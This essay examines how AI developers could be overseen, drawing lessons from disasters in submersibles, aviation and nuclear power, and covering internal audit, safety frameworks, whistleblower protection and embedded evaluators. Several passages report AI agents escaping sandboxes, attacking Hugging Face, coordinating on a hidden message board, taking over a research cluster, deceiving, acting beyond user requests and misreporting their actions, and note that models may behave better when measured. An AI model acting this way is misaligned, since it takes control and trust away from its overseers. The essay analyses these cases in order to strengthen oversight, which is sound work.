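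It is hard to attribute Rush's conduct to honest error, wishful thinking or deceit alone. He dived in *Titan* himself, so he presumably believed in it. But he also sent the Coast Guard a fraudulent letter about his experience at sea to obtain a credential, according to a Courthouse News account of the report. People who trust a machine may lie to get past those who would check it, because they see the check as a formality. Rush's death is also evidence against the idea that AI developers will be careful enough because they would suffer in a catastrophe too, since he had as much to lose from a failure as anyone could.

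Other commercial submersibles had a strong safety record, which the Coast Guard attributes partly to established protocols for deep-sea work. But much of the guidance was voluntary, and OceanGate ignored it. The NTSB named inadequate guidance and regulation as a contributing cause. In the US Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), Jason Neubauer, who led the Coast Guard's inquiry, called for stronger oversight and for clear options for people with new designs. Providing such options is sensible, because an inventor who sees no lawful way to try something new has more reason to avoid the regulator.

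### Boeing's checks on Boeing

Boeing needed approval from its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS had wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

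After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

Under a programme that Congress had required, the FAA delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers, so Boeing employees checked some of Boeing's designs on the government's behalf. This made good practical sense, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could hardly hire enough people to match them. But Boeing also had a say in what the FAA would look at. It did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and the committee concluded, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America,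 that Boeing was trying to avoid closer scrutiny and extra training for pilots. A regulator can still check the results of a test it lets a company run, but it is much harder to check something that the company has described as unimportant.

Delegation was only part of the problem. Hiring more experts might not have helped, because the FAA sometimes overruled the ones it had, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Regulators also grounded the MAX only after its second crash, which shows that the power to stop a dangerous activity does little good if regulators wait for proof before using it.

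The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, admitted that the certification system could improve but denied that it was broken. Dickson had a point, because flying had become very safe over the decades in which the FAA had used delegation. Two crashes of one model show that a company can get a dangerous design through the system, but they are weak evidence that the system as a whole does not work.

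### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which found that the main problems were with people rather than equipment. According to Physics Today, the operators' mistakes turned an incident into a serious accident, but their training was deficient, their procedures were unclear and the control room was badly designed. The training had met Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) standards. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that Kemeny's commission called those standards "shallow".

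Nuclear plants had operated for many years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices*, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction", which helps explain why several steps that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident were not taken. The safety record was genuine, but it came from ordinary operation and gave little indication of how operators would cope in an emergency.

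The regulator had come to think much like the industry. Congress had created the NRC in 1974 partly to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it, yet one of the NRC's commissioners thought it was still trying to nurture a growing industry. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes how the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic" if it affected a number of plants. The NRC could then license each plant without solving the problem, so widespread faults became easier to set aside. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, could tempt a regulator to set that challenge aside for the same reason.

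Kemeny's commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends teams to inspect every American nuclear plant about once every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other power companies, who know what a well-run plant looks like and where problems are hidden in a badly run one. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the heads of its member companies, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face peers who know it.

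Those executives have good reason to care, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry. The industry's mutual insurer also requires plants to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a plant money.

INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. This encourages plant staff to be frank, but the public has to trust an industry body's opinion of its own members. Companies have a further reason to listen to INPO's private criticism because the NRC can fine a plant or shut it down. The NRC also changed its rules after the accident, so it is difficult to say how much of the later improvement in safety was due to INPO.

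AI developers could copy INPO's inspections more easily than its peer pressure. Most American power companies in 1979 were local monopolies with few secrets to protect from one another. Frontier developers compete fiercely, and an inspector from a rival company might learn information that makes the race more dangerous. Insurance would also be harder to arrange, because insurers have little past experience to help them price the risk of an AI disaster.

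### A randomised test of inspections

Accident inquiries can't show how much good inspection does overall, because nobody investigates the accidents that inspectors prevented. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is also misleading. Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, and injuries there may fall afterwards only because the year before was unusually bad. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparison studies of inspections can be highly inaccurate.

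California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allowed a fairer comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) reported in testimony to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' ability to stay in business.

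This is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm without crippling the businesses inspected, but it applies only partly to AI. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) covered firms with a single plant, and the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards that they knew how to recognise. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, whereas a study of 818 workplaces could not detect an effect on a disaster that strikes one in 10,000. The researchers also did not measure inventiveness, which critics of strict AI oversight most fear losing.

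Other experimental evidence suggests that an inspector's independence matters too. Industrial auditors in India reported pollution more truthfully once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like the known AI incidents, these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often overconfidence ends in disaster. They are more useful for showing how people who are supposed to stop overconfidence fail to do so.

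Unlike these industries, AI has no settled science of failure. An engineer can calculate the load that will break a steel beam, but nobody can calculate which instruction will make a model misbehave. A safety certificate would therefore mean less for an AI system than for a submersible, and the danger of being "compliant and not safe" would be greater. But NASA did not understand the erosion of its O-rings, and OceanGate did not know the strength of its hull. Both should have stopped until someone could explain what had happened. An AI developer can do the same without a complete theory of how its models work.

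AI developers also lack long operating records. Benjamin and colleagues examined how far the true initial risk of other new technologies exceeded the risk from known causes:

| Technology | True initial risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 times |
| American Atlas rocket | about 3 times |
| American Delta rocket | about equal |
| Nuclear reactors (melting of the core) | 4 to 10 times the official prediction |

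Delta did well because its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. A new AI model that closely resembles its predecessor may be like Delta, but one with a new ability, such as breaking out of sandboxes, is more like the early Soviet rockets. Nobody has worked out the equivalent figure for AI, but a developer that presents its first estimate of an unfamiliar risk should expect the true risk to be several times higher, even if it calculated honestly.

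For the rockets, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. AI developers could in principle learn much faster, since they can run a model millions of times, while NASA flew the shuttle only 135 times. But they have to notice the faults first, and Anthropic had the record of its model's January attack for months before anyone read it. Similarly, Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell substantially only after events such as the two disasters had made the main dangers obvious.

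The greatest difference is that an AI system may behave strategically. An O-ring does not behave better when somebody is measuring it, but a model may, so a team like NASA's software testers could not put as much trust in a good result. Inspectors in older industries have long experience with strategic people, and have learned to arrive unannounced, read original records and interview staff away from their managers. These methods could reveal that an AI company was hiding something, but not that its model was. The older industries therefore offer a great deal of guidance on one of Bostrom's two agency problems, whether the public can trust the developers, but very little on the other, whether the developers can trust the AI system.

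The lessons about people apply best to AI, and one is to decide in advance what counts as failure. Feynman found that NASA had loosened its standards for the shuttle's engines as well as its boosters. The FAA treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, some people at NASA proposed to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI company under pressure to release a model could just as easily decide that an agent's escape was only a misconfiguration. That would be harder if the company's safety case already listed the events that would prove it wrong, and if somebody outside the project had to approve any change to the list.

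Overseers can also make mistakes. NASA obeyed a federal directive to stop using Freon when it applied foam to the space shuttle's fuel tank. More foam then came loose, and the total risk to the crew rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. When an overseer orders a change to a dangerous machine, somebody needs to test it as sceptically as they would test the builder's own ideas.

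## Can a company's own board and risk managers restrain its leaders?

A company's board can usually dismiss the chief executive, which gives it the formal power to stop any project. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. NASA's senior reviewers had the same problem when they relied on the shuttle teams' own analysis. Internal oversight can work well when leaders have made an honest mistake and would want to hear about it, but it is much weaker when they have already made up their minds.

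### The three-lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, or "lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could do the same.

The first line is the people who do the risky work, and they are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, the research lead in charge of a training run would have to identify what could go wrong, put safeguards in place and report the risk that remains. Responsibility passes up through the managers to one senior executive, such as the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting it between several executives, because each would then feel less responsible.

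The second line is the chief risk officer's team, the company's lawyers and its compliance staff. They give the first line expertise it lacks and challenge its judgements. They do not run the project, but they are part of management and usually answer to the chief executive.

The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. Its head reports to the board, usually through an audit committee, rather than to management. If the chief risk officer tells the board that the risk of a serious failure is 1 in 10,000, internal audit might report that nobody has tested the assumptions behind that figure. Of the three lines, only internal audit is independent of the company's leaders, so it is the only one that counts as institutional oversight.

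The model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, especially among banks. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and its popularity is not good evidence that it does. Some research covers internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Those perceptions may be mistaken, though, and they are much weaker evidence than California's randomised workplace inspections provide.

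### A disputed training run

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that it expects to be much better at hacking than its predecessor. An engineer discovers that the training environment can reach an outside server, and nobody can explain why. The engineer wants three weeks to investigate. A rival will probably release a similar model within two months.

The research lead blocks the connection and decides that the run can start, since the known fault is gone. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2026, when it fixed one flaw in its sandbox and restarted its evaluations two days later.

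The chief risk officer's team disagrees. One unexplained connection suggests there may be others, so the team wants specialists to try to break out of the environment before the run begins. The dispute goes to the chief executive, who sides with the research lead and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf.

Internal audit can examine whether the company followed its own rules and whether the board has accurate information, but it has no authority to decide whether the run should go ahead. In this case, it would tell the audit committee that the chief executive had overruled the risk team and that nobody had tested the environment. The directors could then order a delay or, as a last resort, replace the chief executive.

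A determined chief executive has several ways to keep the warning from getting that far. Bonuses tied to the launch date would give the research lead a reason not to write the problem down. The company could also avoid a new review by describing the run as a continuation of one it had already approved. Boeing similarly avoided scrutiny of MCAS by not classifying it as critical to safety.

If the risk team objects anyway, the chief executive can overrule its head, replace that person, or tell the board that the matter is settled. Internal audit is harder to silence because it has its own line to the board. But the chief executive may be able to keep auditors away from technical evidence by citing security, or start the run before they arrive. Boards typically approve an audit plan for the coming year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al.,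 2025) describes faster reviews of six to eight weeks, but also reports that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. In the example, the run would have been going for weeks before even a fast review ended.

A simple rule would make most of these tactics harder. If the chief risk officer objected in writing, the run could not start until a board committee had heard both sides. The officer would need the right to speak to the committee without the chief executive present, and only the board should be able to dismiss the officer. Internal audit could check in advance that everyone understood the rule and that the company was not relabelling new runs as old ones. Internal audit is better suited to these checks than to catching a single bad decision in time.

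Under this rule, an overcautious risk officer could delay safe projects. Requiring the committee to decide within a few days would limit the delay. The committee could also let a run go ahead despite the objection, so the officer could force a discussion but not veto the run.

### Internal audit and its critics

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. An audit of a model might check whether tests for dangerous abilities are reliable. It is expensive and soon out of date, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems includes monitoring, access controls and incident response. A governance audit examines who may approve a release and what they must know first. This is the cheapest kind, but it can find good procedures at a company with poor security. In 2017, the credit-reporting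 company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but hackers still got in through a known flaw it had failed to patch.

Before July 2026, the most useful kind of audit at OpenAI might have been one of the surrounding systems. Auditors could have compared the company's riskiest activities with what its monitors covered. They would have found that the monitors did not cover hacking tests run with reduced safeguards. This would not have required special insight into how the models worked.

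*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) accepts critics' objection that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and correcting them might have delayed the release by weeks or months more. Schuett argues that such a delay can still be in the company's own interest, and points out that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

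The Bard example is not very convincing. Risk management auditors might not have caught a few factual errors in a demonstration, and the company was hurrying because it feared falling behind. A better reply is that most audits do not have to delay a release. Auditors can examine monitoring and decision-making at any time, and save urgent reviews for the most dangerous projects.

A more serious objection is that senior executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, even when the organisation chart makes them independent. Auditors have lunch with the people they audit, and may hope to work for them one day. Schuett's answer is to add outside auditors and independent testers. Boards can also help by controlling the audit chief's appointment, pay and dismissal. These measures do not remove the problem, but an executive who wanted to hide something would have to influence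 more people.

The third difficulty is finding staff. Few people know both AI and auditing, and auditors who don't understand a model's tests may do little more than check that the forms are complete. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent audit chief inside the company who brings in specialists when necessary. The most sensitive material can then stay with insiders. A young company can begin with outsiders and build its own team later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024.

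### What twelve developers have promised

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", earned less than firm ones. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them.

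Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades more experience, but governance is an area in which AI developers could copy others. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that adopted the best existing promise on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

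The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The table shows how the two highest scorers overall, OpenAI and Anthropic, did on several internal checks.

| Internal check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest score among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
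| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Safe ways for staff to speak up | 25% | 90% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |

OpenAI and Anthropic have almost opposite strengths, so each could improve a great deal by copying the other. But both leave the main decisions to the people whom oversight is meant to restrain. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. At Anthropic, the framework that the researchers rated gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. It is unclear whether this officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them, and someone who does both cannot be an independent check.

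The ratings are based on what companies say in their safety frameworks, which may differ from what they do. A company may have an excellent internal audit team that its framework never mentions, or it may fail to follow its framework. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and that framework came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

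Other ratings can rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The frameworks also change. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but a later version of its framework mentions only an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that had earned it first place. The new version dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues have since revised their paper but still rate Anthropic's older framework, so its lead may be out of date.

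### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's framework allows the committee to demand reports from the company's leaders and review their decisions, which the board can reverse.

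The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for governance commitments from the company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

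These are real powers, but the people who hold them may be too close to the company. When the agreement took effect, Altman and everyone else on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The agreement is clearest about releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal tests. A committee that waited for a release decision would have been too late to prevent the attack. The committee could have demanded better safeguards in May or June, but only if somebody had told it about the warning signs.

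Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, but it has no power over projects. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust so that it would eventually choose a majority of the board. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues rated, the Trust also receives the company's safety reports and gives its views on policy changes.

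The Trust cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run. It would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them with people who agreed, and the run might be over by then. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is more independent of the company's leaders than OpenAI's committee is, but slower to act. The committee is therefore best suited to disputes about an upcoming release, while the Trust is best suited to long disagreements about the company's direction.

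### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board.

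Schuett writes that the directors reportedly felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them, but warns that many details are not public. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, that the dispute was not about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

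The crisis therefore tested whether a board can dismiss a popular chief executive who wants to stay, not whether it can stop a dangerous project. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but they could not run a company whose staff were about to leave. They had also explained so little to the staff that it was easy to believe they had acted on a whim.

If an audit team had compared what the board heard with what had happened, the directors might have been able to show staff why they were worried, or to settle the matter without dismissing anyone. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. The board may also have simply made a bad decision that the staff corrected. Either way, future directors have learned that they may lose their own seats if they remove a chief executive, so they may be slower to try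 it even when they have good reason.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI did restrain itself on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them first. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to report its actions accurately.

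OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The first two lines worked as they should, because people close to the model found and reported a problem, and the company acted before the public could use the model. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use.

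The decision was probably expensive. Investors do not like it when a company cancels a product, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Nothing suggests that Altman wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and lost the argument. In August he had written that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. The company had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August only after setting stricter safety and security requirements. The decision to shelve the model is good evidence that OpenAI's testers can influence leaders who are willing to listen, but it is little evidence that anyone inside the company could have stopped leaders who were unwilling to.

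Outside pressure may have contributed too. By late September, OpenAI was under investigation in Alabama and California, and another incident involving a deceptive model would have been very hard to explain. A year earlier, OpenAI might have made a different decision with the same test results.

### Employees who speak up

Staff had great influence in both cases. In 2023 they used it to bring back a chief executive, and in 2026 their warnings helped stop a release. An individual employee has much less power than 700 colleagues acting together, and much more to fear. But an engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem may be the only person who can tell the board.

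Schuett suggests taking such concerns to internal audit. Auditors do not answer to the manager in question and can go straight to the directors. They also work inside the company, so an employee can show them confidential material without making it public. The employee still has to trust that the auditors are independent, and capture would be especially harmful here because it could expose the employee who complained.

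Some developers have made their own promises to whistleblowers. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues rated, Anthropic let staff report violations of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to impose agreements that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 25% on this point because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

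Legal protection matters more than a company's promise, which the company can withdraw. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The employee need only have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the report, and inform their directors and officers about such reports every quarter, though they need not inform an executive whom a report accuses.

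If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. This high standard should make companies more hesitant to dismiss someone who has just complained.

The law has large gaps, however. Its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify, and neither may a contractor. The law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

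An OpenAI employee who saw agents using a secret message board in May 2026 might have thought that managers were ignoring it. That employee might not have worked on safety incidents, and would have found it hard to argue at the time that the message board could lead to 50 deaths. A broader California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But it is not necessarily illegal for an agent to leave its sandbox, and an employee who is unsure whether the law applies may decide it is safer to say nothing.

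## What can outside evaluators find out?

Outside evaluators can find faults that a company's staff have missed or kept quiet about, but only where the company's leaders let them look. Until 2026, they could usually examine little besides the model. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each let a few evaluators work inside the company, and the heads of both have promised more such access. How much the public learns now depends on both the evaluators' skill and the terms they accept.

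### Four degrees of access

Suppose a developer claims that agents in its hacking tests cannot reach the internet, and that its staff would notice and stop any that did. OpenAI relied on a similar claim in July 2026.

Anyone can test a public model by sending it requests. Users can find faults in the product this way, as Grok's users did within hours. But they cannot tell whether the developer's claim is true, because the hacking tests may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, in an environment customers never see.

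Developers also let selected outsiders test a model before its release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. Such tests might show that the model can hack well enough to escape from a typical sandbox. That would be a reason to doubt the claim, but it would not establish whether this particular sandbox would hold the model. A low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless because, as OpenAI points out, results depend partly on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. A model that fails with one harness may succeed with a better one.

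Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise during internal use or depend on the procedures and monitors around the model. Apollo, which specialises in studying AI systems that deceive their developers, thinks such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

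A third group of evaluators can study internal models and read confidential information without working at the company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts could appear in the public one. An evaluator with this access might learn that the monitors do not cover hacking tests. But the evaluator still relies heavily on the company's description of itself, so the company's honest mistakes end up in the evaluation. In June 2026, OpenAI would presumably have told METR, truthfully, that it had tested its sandbox.

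An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the company's systems, staff and documents. To check the claim about hacking tests, the evaluator could try to break out of the sandbox, plant a violation and time the response, read old alerts, and ask the people on call what they had done about them. Someone with that access at OpenAI in early July might have found the alert of 27 June and asked why the run had continued.

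In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found weaknesses the company had not known about. According to METR, some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In October 2026, outside testers also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Even an embedded evaluator cannot prove that a sandbox has no undiscovered flaw. An evaluator's findings also go out of date, because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be present continuously, as inspectors are in some other industries.

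### Six days with OpenAI's transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 was much more limited. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises for two days. It invited them back twice, for six days in all.

Outside evaluators are in a far better position when they can ask for more evidence and test whether it is complete than when they receive a single file. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they complained that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then traced 100 random messages from the board to their authors and estimated that the agents in their data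 accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, worth about $400,000 at the normal price.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question is reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

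The questions left out matter more for judging whether OpenAI had overstated its control. The investigators did not assess how well its safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the takeover of its own research cluster on 19 July.

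The outside evaluators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could request data but not search the company's systems for it. They did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR negotiated a useful protection against misuse of this power. The cover includes a statement on whether OpenAI made any undisclosed removals that were important to the conclusions, and in this case it had made none. OpenAI did limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changes to emphasis and tone.

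METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. In a footnote, METR admits that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. A company can influence an evaluator in this way without making any threats, because it is free to refuse the next visit.

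Still, the investigators started work within nine days of OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible, while the congressional inquiry into the 737 MAX took 18 months. They produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour that did not rely only on OpenAI's statements. The public should treat this account as good evidence of what the agents did that week but should not use it to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

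### OpenAI's protocol of November 2026

In September, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, following a similar pledge by Dario Amodei. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups that will take part in a pilot. They include Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

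| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits. OpenAI also plans a second assessment, of its monitors |
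| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a public report on released models only |

Each group of assessors gets the access its work requires, which may include unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records. The group can ask for more during the assessment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

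*Secure workspace.* Assessors work on site at OpenAI, and Transluce will use devices that OpenAI provides. This is partly a concession to OpenAI, but it also makes deeper access possible, because when evaluators work remotely, a hacker who steals their login details might be able to copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards. But a company can usually see what people do on its own computers, so evaluators may find it hard to follow a lead without the company noticing.

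Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to the company's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which matters if the executives are the problem.

Apollo may talk to OpenAI employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

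The protocol provides for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which generally stop evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest risks.

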